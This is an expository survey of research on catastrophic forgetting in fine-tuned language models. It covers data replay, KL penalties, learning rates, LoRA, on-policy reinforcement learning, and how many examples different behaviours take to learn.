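Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that better models tend to have lower inoculation costs. The comparison with ESIM strongly supports this. ESIM lost 5 to 7 points, while BERT and RoBERTa always lost fewer than 3, and the gap is similar on all five probes.

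RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on every probe, both before and after training, but it lost more on four of the five. Its average loss across all five was 1.45 points, compared with 1.17 for BERT. RoBERTa also had less to learn. On definitions, it gained 12 points and lost 1.33, while BERT gained 28 and lost 1.15.

This doesn't mean that RoBERTa is more prone to forgetting. The two models' drops in accuracy differ by 0.18 to 0.87 points, or about 7 to 35 of the 4,000 science questions. A different random seed or a slightly different learning rate could easily account for that.

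The two models also stopped at different probe scores, RoBERTa at 89.3% on definitions and BERT at 84.1%. When RoBERTa passed 84.1%, it may have lost less on science than BERT had. The selection rule could then have selected a later version that was better at definitions and slightly worse at science. Ranking the models by how much they lose on science would require comparing them at the same probe score, with several seeds for each. RoBERTa's extra training on reading comprehension also complicates the comparison.

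The data therefore show a difference between the transformers and ESIM but aren't enough to rank the transformers. They also don't show which feature of the transformers kept their losses on the original task small, because BERT and RoBERTa differed from ESIM in design, size and pretraining. Richardson and Sabharwal tested a version of ESIM with word representations from the pretrained model ELMo. It did no better than ordinary ESIM before training on the probes, but they don't report how much performance it lost on the original task after that training, so we can't tell whether pretraining made the difference.

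The loss on the original task isn't always small for transformers, either. RoBERTa-large lost over seven points on its original test after training on 100 of the edited table examples from Gupta and colleagues, who had expected it to handle both the original and the edited examples.

The multiple-choice format may explain part of the difference. RoBERTa probably did worse on the tables partly because it gave the label "neutral" too rarely. The science models score each answer on its own content, so they have no fixed label to overuse or neglect. The science questions and the probes also share a five-choice format and draw on some of the same knowledge, which should make it easier to learn one without forgetting the other.

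### Shortcuts, longer chains and whole concepts

The hypernymy probe contains an artifact. When Richardson and Sabharwal trained a version of RoBERTa on the answer choices alone, it scored 57.3% on hypernymy. The same kind of model scored only 28.6% on definitions, not far above guessing. ESIM reached 52.9% on hypernymy with the questions, so the artifact could account for its entire improvement there.

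Richardson and Sabharwal tried several ways of filtering the hypernymy data and couldn't identify the cause. It may be how the program picks wrong answers. The correct answer is always more general than the word in the question, while many of the wrong answers are equally general or more specific. A model could then do well by picking whichever answer sounds most general.

They did fix a similar problem in the word-sense probe. In an early version, a simple network given only the answers scored 56%, partly because many wrong definitions came from dictionary entries without an example sentence. These definitions evidently differed from the others in some recognisable way. Removing them lowered the network's score to about 35% on the development questions.

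Even the best model did worse on longer chains of categories. On hyponymy questions whose wrong answers were closely related concepts, RoBERTa's accuracy before probe training fell from 47% with one step to 15% with four. Guessing scores 20%, so the model must have been biased towards some of the wrong answers. Training on the probe raised the scores, but questions with more steps remained harder.

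This weakens the claim that RoBERTa had the full ability from the start. The model may encode the facts that a terrier is a dog and that a dog is an animal, yet fail to combine them. It may also have learned common pairs such as "terrier" and "animal" directly from text, without combining the two facts. The probe can't distinguish these possibilities because it records only the model's answer.

Richardson and Sabharwal also applied a stricter standard, under which a model passes a concept only if it gets every question about it right. These questions cover different links from the concept and repeat them with different wrong answers. The table shows RoBERTa's results on the development questions after probe training. The last column is a rough calculation of how many concepts it would pass if its errors were spread at random and every concept had the average number of questions.

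| Probe | Questions per concept | Single questions right | Concepts entirely right | Expected with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 10 | 89.0% | 75.0% | 31% |
| Synonymy | 6 | 81.2% | 61.7% | 29% |
| Hypernymy | 5 | 77.7% | 54.0% | 28% |
| Hyponymy | 11 | 81.2% | 36.7% | 10% |

RoBERTa's scores are much lower under this standard, especially on hyponymy, where it passes little more than a third of the concepts. But the scores are well above what random errors would produce, so it seems to answer reliably on some concepts and poorly on others. The calculation exaggerates this unevenness somewhat, because concepts with only one or two questions are easier to pass than the average suggests.

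The low hyponymy score is also partly due to the number of questions. To pass the concept "oppose", a model has to answer all 24 questions about the verb correctly, including whether protesting and vetoing are ways of opposing something. RoBERTa got 21 right and ESIM got 5, so both failed.

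## How much old data is enough, and why it works

Richardson and Sabharwal added one or two old science questions for every new one, which doubled or tripled the length of training. Later experiments with language models suggest that one old example in a hundred can sometimes be enough.

### The missing constraint

Each fine-tuning update changes the weights to lower the loss on the new examples, and that loss doesn't depend on how the model handles anything else. If BERT trains only on Dave puzzles, an update can lower the puzzle loss while making the model worse at ordinary inference. Both tasks use the same weights, so BERT's answers on the old task change as training continues.

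Replay puts the old task back into the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}.$$

The first term is the loss on the new examples, and the second is a loss on old ones, weighted by $\lambda$. An update that damages the old predictions raises the second term, and later updates reverse the damage.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a tiny language model that learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing the digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. With replay, it retained its ability to do all of them.

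The replay loss can take two forms. One is the ordinary prediction loss, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of old text. The other penalises any change in the model's predictions on that text, using a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. The usual measure of change is the KL divergence. If $p_{\text{old}}(v)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the current model give to token $v$, it is

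$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p_{\text{old}}(v) \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}.$$

Suppose the old text contains "She sat by the fire", and the original model gave "fire" and "window" a probability of 50% each after "the". If fine-tuning changes these to 90% and 10%, the prediction loss on "fire" falls from 1 bit to 0.15, but the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.74 bits. Minimising the prediction loss therefore encourages the change, while minimising the KL divergence discourages it.

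Other old sentences will have "window" in that place, and over enough text the errors tend to cancel. Marek and colleagues show that the two losses have the same gradient on average when the original model generated the old text. But the KL version gives a less noisy signal, because it compares all the probabilities at every position instead of using only the token that happened to come next.

With a replay fraction of $r$, a model needs $1/(1-r)$ times as many steps to get through the same number of new examples:

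| Old examples per new example | $r$ | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 99 | 1% | 1.01 times as many |
| 1 per 1 | 1/2 | twice as many |
| 2 per 1 | 2/3 | three times as many |
| 9 per 1 | 90% | ten times as many |

When old and new examples go into one pool, the fraction of old examples, $r$, also sets the weight on the old loss, $\lambda = r/(1-r)$. One-to-one mixing gives the two losses equal weight, and 1% replay gives the old loss about a hundredth of the weight of the new one. Researchers can instead set the amount and the weight separately. Marek and colleagues usually drew one old passage for every four new ones, and in some experiments they gave the average loss on the old passages ten times the weight. Replay fractions from different studies are hard to compare unless we also know the weights.

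### One percent

The best-known figure comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five language models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. In 1,500 runs, they fine-tuned each model separately on 12 kinds of text, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens and a replay fraction of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5%. From each run they took the version with the lowest loss on held-out text of the new kind and measured how much its loss on web text had risen.

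A single formula fits the results closely:

$$L_{\text{old}} = L_{\text{old}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Br)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

$L_{\text{old}}^{0}$ is the loss on web text before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of new tokens and $N$ is the number of parameters. Bethune and colleagues fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text. More new data causes more forgetting because the model trains longer before its loss on new text stops falling. A larger model forgets less. Replay appears only as a multiplier of $N$, so it reduces forgetting as much as making the model $1 + Br$ times larger would.

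The constant $B$ therefore measures how much replay helps. For a set of mathematics exercises, $B$ is 9,135, so 1% replay helps as much as using a model about 92 times as large. For Wikipedia, it is 287, so 1% replay helps as much as using a model about four times as large. The following table gives estimates, calculated from the fitted constants, of how much the smallest model's loss on web text rises after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens.

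| New text | $B$ | Rise without replay | Rise with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 9,135 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 1,849 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Scientific papers | 544 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Computer code | 1,512 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning on text very unlike web pages causes the most forgetting, and replay helps most there. Wikipedia resembles the pretraining data, so fine-tuning on it causes little forgetting. With 1% replay, the rise is small in every row but never zero. Part of the remaining rise is the constant $E$, which is about 0.05 for every kind of text and which replay can't remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undoes some of the improvement made in that last stage.

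A little old data is probably enough because the two tasks seldom conflict. A large network has many settings of its weights that suit the new text, and some of them also suit the old text. Without replay, nothing in training favours the settings that suit both. Replaying old data penalises errors on the old text, and even a weak penalty favours those settings unless the new task conflicts strongly with the old one.

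One percent can also be a fair amount of text. In one of Bethune and colleagues' runs, it came to about 600,000 tokens by the time the model performed best. They used fresh web text in all but one experiment, where they limited the supply to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. When the new dataset was large and the supply of old text was small, the model saw the same old passages many times, began to memorise them, and forgot more of everything else.

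Replay also protects individual facts. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) trained language models on short biographies and then on new text. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new text substantially reduced forgetting.

### When one percent is too little

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) further trained much larger models, of 4 to 35 billion parameters, on legal or German text. Small fractions of old data look far less effective in their results. When a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model learned legal text with 10% replay, its loss on general text still rose by 0.125 and its accuracy on general tasks fell by 6.7 points.

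The two studies may conflict less than this suggests. A rise of 0.125 is about what remains in the table above after 1% replay, although the models and texts differ too much for an exact comparison. Bethune and colleagues measured only the loss on web text, and a rise in loss that looks small can evidently accompany a drop in accuracy that users would notice.

Thede and colleagues also kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so every old passage replaced a new one. With this limit, more replay reduced forgetting but slowed the learning of legal or German text. Bethune and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving on the new text, so with replay the models took longer to train but learned almost as much.

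A fixed fraction of old data also includes material the model isn't forgetting. Thede and colleagues propose choosing the data during training instead. They score each old passage by how much its loss has risen since training began, and each new passage by how far its current loss exceeds that of a specialist model that has already learned the new text. At each step, the model trains on the higher-scoring half of the candidates. For example, an old passage whose loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.3 scores 0.3, so it takes precedence over a new passage on which the model's loss is only 0.1 above the specialist's.

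At the start every old passage scores zero, so the model trains only on new text. Replay increases as the model starts to forget, and in one German experiment it made up 24% of all training. On legal text, the method cut the rise in loss from 0.125 to 0.071 and the drop in accuracy from 6.7 points to 4.9, while the model learned the new text equally well. But someone has to train the specialist first, and the model has to score twice as many passages as it trains on.

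How much replay a model needs also depends on how intense the new training is. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studies 9-billion-parameter models that first learned to reason from a set of repeated solutions and then trained on general instructions. When this second stage was a gentle 60 updates, making 6.25% of each batch old material kept the extra loss of reasoning accuracy within three points, the limit the experimenters had set in advance for counting the loss as prevented. In harsher tests, replay reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

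One percent is therefore a reasonable first guess for a small language model learning from a modest amount of text, but it may be too little for a large model that trains for a long time on something very new.

### When old data improves the new task

Richardson and Sabharwal noticed that old science questions sometimes also improved scores on their new word-knowledge probes. Kotha and Liang found the same effect in a much more controlled setting in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026).

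The researchers pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. For the comparison without replay, they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the new data. They then mixed web text into the fine-tuning data and shortened pretraining by the number of steps this added, so that total training stayed the same.

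The benefit of replay is measured as data efficiency, which is how many times more new data the model would need without replay to reach the same loss. It was 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. Training on 4 million tokens of instructions with replay therefore did as much as training on about 7.5 million without it.

Bethune and colleagues found that replay barely changed the loss on new text, though it helped somewhat when the new data was scarce. Their result may differ from Kotha and Liang's because they stopped at 5% replay, whereas Kotha and Liang tried fractions from 25% upwards.

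The effect also appears in larger models. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human demonstrations of how to navigate websites. Its accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and mixing in general instructions raised it by up to 4.5 points. These instructions helped more than demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset, which suggests the benefit doesn't depend on similarity to the new task. In another experiment, a Llama model of the same size learned Basque from 200 million tokens, and replaying general web text raised its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2 points.

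The 8-billion-parameter results are harder to interpret than the small-scale ones. Replay made the fine-tuning longer, and in the web-navigation experiment Kotha and Liang used an earlier paper's settings instead of retuning them for the runs without replay. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training steps.

Kotha and Liang offer two explanations. The first is that the loss jumps during the first few steps of fine-tuning, when the kind of text suddenly changes. Replay makes the change less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover.

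The second is overfitting, in which a model fits the accidental details of a small dataset. One example is a linear regression with 400 unknowns that first learns from plentiful old data and then adjusts to a few noisy points from a slightly different problem. When there are fewer new points than unknowns, the adjustment can fit the noise perfectly and make the predictions worse. Mixing in old points limits how far the noise can move the solution.

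This second account is plausible but incomplete. In the regression, a simple penalty on large adjustments works even better than replay. The nearest equivalent for language models is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, but it added less than 2 points in the web-navigation experiment. Replay must have some effect in language models that weight decay doesn't.

The benefit also depends on how new the material is to the model. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the code into pretraining, replay during fine-tuning no longer helped. Early exposure can help more than replay. In a second set of experiments, with a better learning-rate schedule, replay alone gave a data efficiency of 1.85 for mathematics and 2.06 for instructions. Moving some of the new data into pretraining as well raised these figures to 2.49 and 4.80, but added nothing to the 1.53 that replay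 gave for code.

Replay also can't make up for late exposure. A language model trained on a little symbolic music notation throughout pretraining, then fine-tuned on it without replay, predicts new music better than one trained on the notation only during fine-tuning, with 10% replay. Raising the replay to 20% slows overfitting but doesn't close the gap. This finding is useful mainly to people who still control the pretraining.

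### Replay without the old data

Most developers who fine-tune a language model don't have its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues show that the model can often generate a replacement, because a model trained to predict text can also write it.

One experiment used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on educational web text and fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Without replay, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much of the web text. A KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and it worked equally well on real web text and on text the model had written itself. Using the ordinary prediction loss instead was only slightly worse.

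A chatbot seems a harder case, because its later training teaches it to answer users rather than write web pages. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document. It wrote the beginnings of various texts, including a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. A KL penalty on the text the model had written almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

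Marek and colleagues also tried substitute text from the pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3. With the KL penalty, it worked as well as the self-written text. With the ordinary prediction loss, Llama forgot more than it did with no replay. They suggest that the prediction loss made Llama learn yet another unfamiliar kind of text. The KL penalty doesn't have this effect, because it only keeps Llama's predictions close to its earlier ones, whatever the text.

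Substitute text doesn't always do harm under the ordinary loss. Kotha and Liang used it in both of their experiments with Llama. Thede and colleagues used Nvidia's pretraining data in place of the Qwen models' own, and it still reduced forgetting, though by less when measured on general tasks than when measured by the loss. A developer who has to use substitute text can lower the risk with the KL penalty, which also requires running the original model on the old text.

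If the penalty only preserves earlier predictions, the text may not need to make sense. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CFA* by penalising changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens. The penalty was smaller for a switch to a similar word than for a switch to an unrelated one. Random sequences did worse than carefully selected real examples when there were only a few of either, but did as well or better with a moderate number.

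Much of the protection therefore comes from the frozen model's predictions, and the text mainly provides places to compare them. According to Kumar and colleagues' theory, random sequences prevent incidental drift, but abilities close to the new task need relevant examples. A model learning Dave puzzles might keep its knowledge of geography with random tokens but still need real inference pairs to avoid confusing the puzzles with ordinary inference.

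When the original training data is available, developers can combine it with generated text. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, whose later training data is public. Jupiter-N's developers mixed some of that data with text generated by the unmodified Nemotron model.

### Learning rate and storage capacity

A low learning rate is the simplest protection against forgetting. Large steps quickly lower the loss on the new task, but they also change the weights in ways the task doesn't require, and some of those changes damage old predictions. This helps explain why forgetting depended so much on the settings in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

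Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English until all had the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates until all had the same loss on that too. Lower fine-tuning rates led to less forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without preserving any more English.

Replay removes most of this trade-off. With old text in every batch, the models could train at a high learning rate and reach the target sooner, with little forgetting. Replay makes each pass through the new data longer, but it can take less time overall than training at a very low learning rate.

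The learning rate during pretraining has the opposite effect, and models pretrained at a high rate forgot less afterwards. The usual explanation is that high rates lead to flatter regions of the loss, where a given change in the weights raises the loss less.

Replay fails when the model has no spare capacity. Estimates of how much a language model can store range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or at most about 3 megabytes for 6 million parameters. Marek and colleagues pretrained one 6-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then taught both Spanish with a KL penalty to protect their English. The first model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. In other small or heavily trained models, a strong penalty kept the models from reaching the target for Spanish, while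 a weak one let them reach it but with severe forgetting.

This fits the explanation of why 1% replay can be enough. A penalty on forgetting works by steering the model towards weights that suit both tasks, and a full model may have no such weights. The evidence comes mostly from models with under 50 million parameters, however, and Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring it. (A later section returns to model size and long pretraining.)

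### Does LoRA prevent forgetting?

LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, but this does not automatically protect old abilities. In the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

That result may be partly due to the learning rate. Marek and colleagues used the same low rate for every method, and LoRA usually works best at a higher rate than full fine-tuning. But other work also finds that LoRA alone doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA caused a substantial drop on the original tasks, and that penalizing changes to important weights reduced the drop.

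*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides the best evidence in LoRA's favour. In five repeated runs, BERT learned several language tasks one after another. It lost an average of 19.9 points on the earlier tasks with full fine-tuning, but only 0.6 with LoRA. However, its final average accuracy over all the tasks was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning. Apparently the model forgot less with LoRA because it had learned less to begin with.

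These results are compatible because LoRA limits how the weights can change but does not directly limit how the predictions change. A small set of added weights can still alter the model's answers to old questions, and nothing in the loss prevents this unless training includes replay or a similar penalty.

### Learning from the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the kind discussed so far, a model learns to reproduce answers someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Researchers call training on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just produced. Several studies from 2025 found that on-policy training causes much less forgetting, even without replay.

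Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two approaches on three new tasks. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a larger model. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
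|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

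The losses from supervised fine-tuning are so large that the training settings must be part of the cause. In a separate comparison, where the models learned from their own correct answers, a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the models gained less on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, dealt with this problem by training dozens of versions with each method and comparing the best trade-offs. When Qwen2.5-3B learned mathematics, chemistry or how to use software tools, reinforcement learning again preserved more of its other abilities at the same score on the new task.

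They explain the difference by how much each method changes the model. Most questions have many acceptable answers, and training a model on its own attempts reinforces answers it already tends to give. Someone else's answers may be equally correct but worded in a way the model would rarely produce, so learning them requires a larger change.

They tested this on a small image network that had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity, so "7" was a correct answer for a picture of a 3. Across training methods, the KL divergence between the network's old and new answers on this task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for language models. They then worked out which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

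On this account, on-policy training and replay have a similar effect. Replay keeps the model's predictions on old material steady, while on-policy training keeps its predictions on new material close to those of the original model, which tends to reduce changes on the old material too.

Some results from Chen and colleagues don't fit this neatly. They also had the original model answer the training questions once and then trained it on its own correct answers. Those answers could hardly be closer to what the model already does, yet it forgot a great deal. When they generated new answers at the start of every pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set of answers makes a model overconfident in those particular answers, even if it wrote them itself. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold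 in their experiments. (Self-written replay is a different procedure. It uses text about everything the model knows, whereas these answers all came from the new task.)

Averages may also make reinforcement learning look safer than it is. Kumar and colleagues used it to train 2- to 8-billion-parameter models that handle both images and text on one new domain at a time. Accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell by as much as 67% of its original value, but scores in science and reasoning rose, so the average over other tests hardly changed. With their penalty on random sequences, the worst drop on any test was 9.1%.

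Learning from the model's own output isn't always enough to prevent forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finds that robot-control models forget very little when they learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but only if the models are large and pretrained and the training uses LoRA.

Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers automatically. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the model as its own teacher. One copy sees a worked example, and a second copy learns to match the first copy's predictions without seeing the example. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, this gave higher scores on new tasks and much less forgetting. However, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tested a related form of self-distillation and found it good for specialising in one task but fragile when a model has to keep learning.

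The choice between these methods and replay depends largely on what a developer has. Replay needs old data or a substitute, which the model can generate. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer and a model that already succeeds some of the time, because it can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. BERT could meet the second requirement on the Dave puzzles because it chooses among only three labels, but a language model that has to learn a fact absent from its training data usually couldn't.

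Developers can also combine replay with reinforcement learning. Even within a single task, reinforcement learning can make a model fail questions it used to solve. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested saving the model's successful answers to mathematics and coding problems and replaying them later in training. The model kept more of its earlier successes and finished with higher training rewards.

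## How many examples different kinds of behaviour take

Replay and careful settings protect old abilities whatever a model is learning, but the number of new examples it needs depends much more on the behaviour. RoBERTa made most of its progress on one set of word-meaning questions with 100 examples. Studies of more recent language models report using anywhere from one mathematics problem to over two million worked solutions.

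### An output format

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail. At each step the model wrote 1,024 solutions and was rewarded for those with the right answer. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on 1,209 problems instead gave 73.6%.

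Much of this gain came from a change of format. The model was supposed to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command. It boxed its answer in 60% of its MATH500 solutions before training and in 97% after 60 steps, when its accuracy was 69.8%. When the researchers rewarded any boxed answer, right or wrong, accuracy still rose to 65.4%, a gain four fifths as large.

"Format" here covers more than where the answer goes, because the first thing the model learned was apparently to carry a solution through to an answer. A second language model searched the original outputs for a correct answer anywhere in the text and found one in only 35.8% of them, so the untrained model mostly hadn't reached the right answer. On one problem it wrote "Highlight" over and over.

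The researchers also varied which answer to the sail problem earned the reward:

| Answer that earned the reward | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 36.0% |
| 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, which is more accurate | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| 929,725, which the model never gives | 64.4% |
| None, with training only encouraging varied outputs | 63.4% |

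These are the best test scores from any point in training, so they are somewhat inflated. Still, the last two rows are hard to explain as teaching, because the model gained about 28 points without receiving any reward. The model also gets more practice than "one example" suggests, since it attempts the problem about 61,000 times in 60 steps.

Accuracy on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, showed no sign of forgetting, rising from 48.0% to 52.0% on the easy questions and from 30.2% to 32.2% on the hard ones. But *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows that a change in answer format can also raise such scores. When asked for a runner's average speed, one model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and its version after reinforcement learning put B in a box. A scoring program that accepts only boxed answers marks the first answer wrong. On 500 of the hard ARC questions, the measured gain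 was 30.6 points with this program and 9.8 points with one that accepts both formats.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to format. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe, format accounted for almost none of the gain. These models learned from ordinary training sets, so the figures don't apply directly to the sail problem, but they show how a better format could hide forgetting. If a model loses three points of knowledge but the scoring program can read ten points' worth of answers it previously missed, the score rises by seven.

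### A rule over familiar concepts

To learn a rule, a model needs examples that show how the rule works. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested this with the number zero. They pretrained a GPT-2-sized language model (124 million parameters) on web text with no mathematical symbols and almost no digits. They turned many numbers into words so that the model could still learn about quantities from English. They then trained it on 10,000 sums such as "4+9−8+8=13", in which zero appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10.

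The model failed on sums that involved zero, and so did an identical network without pretraining. The model could add and subtract, but it had the wrong value for 0. In one run, about three quarters of the wrong answers to sums containing a zero matched the result of reading 0 as 4 or 5. When the correct answer was 0, the most common mistake was −1.

Zeng and colleagues then included between 1 and 1,024 sums with zero among the 10,000. With 64 of them, the pretrained model got over 60% of the zero test right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. The network without pretraining consistently needed more of these sums.

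To express this advantage as a number of examples, they compare the two learning curves horizontally. For each number $N$ of zero examples, they take the pretrained model's accuracy and estimate how many examples the other network needs to match it. This usually falls between two tested sizes, so they draw a straight line between them, with the sizes on a logarithmic scale. The saving is

$$1 - \frac{N_{\text{pretrained}}}{N_{\text{matched}}}.$$

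Suppose the pretrained model scores 60% with 64 examples, and the other network scores 50% with 64 and 70% with 256. On a logarithmic scale, 128 is halfway between 64 and 256, so the other network would need about 128 examples to score 60%. The saving is therefore 1 − 64/128, or 50%. The measured saving averaged 48.5% over all sizes and five runs (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%), so pretraining was worth about as much as doubling the number of zero examples.

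It is less clear what in the pretraining helped. Zeng and colleagues suggest that language supports this kind of learning, but they leave open whether the model used words like "nothing" at all. They also trained both networks at the same learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other.

Training also used each of the 64 examples about 160 times, once in each pass through the dataset. The rest of the data was ordinary sums throughout, much as in replay. Zeng and colleagues don't report accuracy on ordinary sums for these runs, so the effect on the original task is unknown.

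### A habit of reasoning

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with long solutions that include repeated checks of their steps. Its accuracy on AIME24, 30 questions from a 2024 American high-school competition, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning the same model on 100,000 solutions from a standard collection instead lowered its accuracy to 6.5%. They argue that the model had already learned the mathematics and needed only a few good demonstrations of how to use it.

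Its scores on nine other tests also rose, including from 48.0% to 66.7% on a test of graduate-level science. All of these were mathematics or science exams, so they don't show whether the model got worse at other things, such as following instructions or refusing harmful requests.

Ye and colleagues had selected their 817 problems from tens of millions and gave much of the credit to this selection. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, dispute that. They trained the same model on randomly chosen solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long, self-checking solutions:

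| New examples | AIME24 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6% |
| 100 | 8.3% |
| 200 | 31.3% |
| 500 | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 63.8% |

In their own test, the LIMO model scored 53.8%, so training on 1,000 random solutions worked at least as well as training on the 817 selected ones. The subject hardly mattered either. Models trained on a thousand solutions scored 51.0% with calculus problems, 55.6% with logic puzzles and 58.6% with geometry. If the model were learning mathematical content, logic puzzles should have helped much less. Short solutions didn't work as well, and neither did solutions written by a Gemini model. These results suggest that the model was learning to reason at length and check its work.

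The drop at 100 examples may simply be due to too little training. With five passes and batches of 32, the model got only about 16 weight updates, compared with about 156 for 1,000 examples. It may have started to imitate the long solutions without learning to finish them. The drop between 10,000 and 20,000 examples is less than one question and probably means nothing. The curve covers only competition mathematics, so it doesn't measure forgetting.

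Much larger datasets can still help. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes seven fine-tuning datasets, ranging from 36,000 to about 2.2 million mathematics and coding solutions, and reports that scores kept improving as the datasets grew. One of the later increases raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 41.3% to 49.3%.

### Whether one problem can teach reasoning

In the sail experiment, rewarding the model for correct answers gave 7.4 points more on MATH500 than rewarding it only for boxing its answer. This gain probably didn't come from the content of the problem, because before training the model could already do every step with high probability except the final cube root. Its average over six mathematics tests also rose by 3.4 points after it had mastered the problem. The model seems to have used the problem more to practise skills it already had than to learn new ones.

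Other researchers question the gain itself. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that the usual chat format severely lowers the score of the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. Reinforcement learning mostly brought the model back to the score it already had without that format. Even random rewards helped it, but they eventually made a Llama model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links such gains to test questions that the Qwen model had memorised. On LiveMathBench, where it found no such memorisation, meaningless rewards brought only a marginal improvement.

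Memorised questions probably don't explain the whole gain. Training on the sail problem also raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, slightly more than training on 1,209 problems did. But this five-point gain is much smaller than Qwen's 37, and the Llama runs were unstable.

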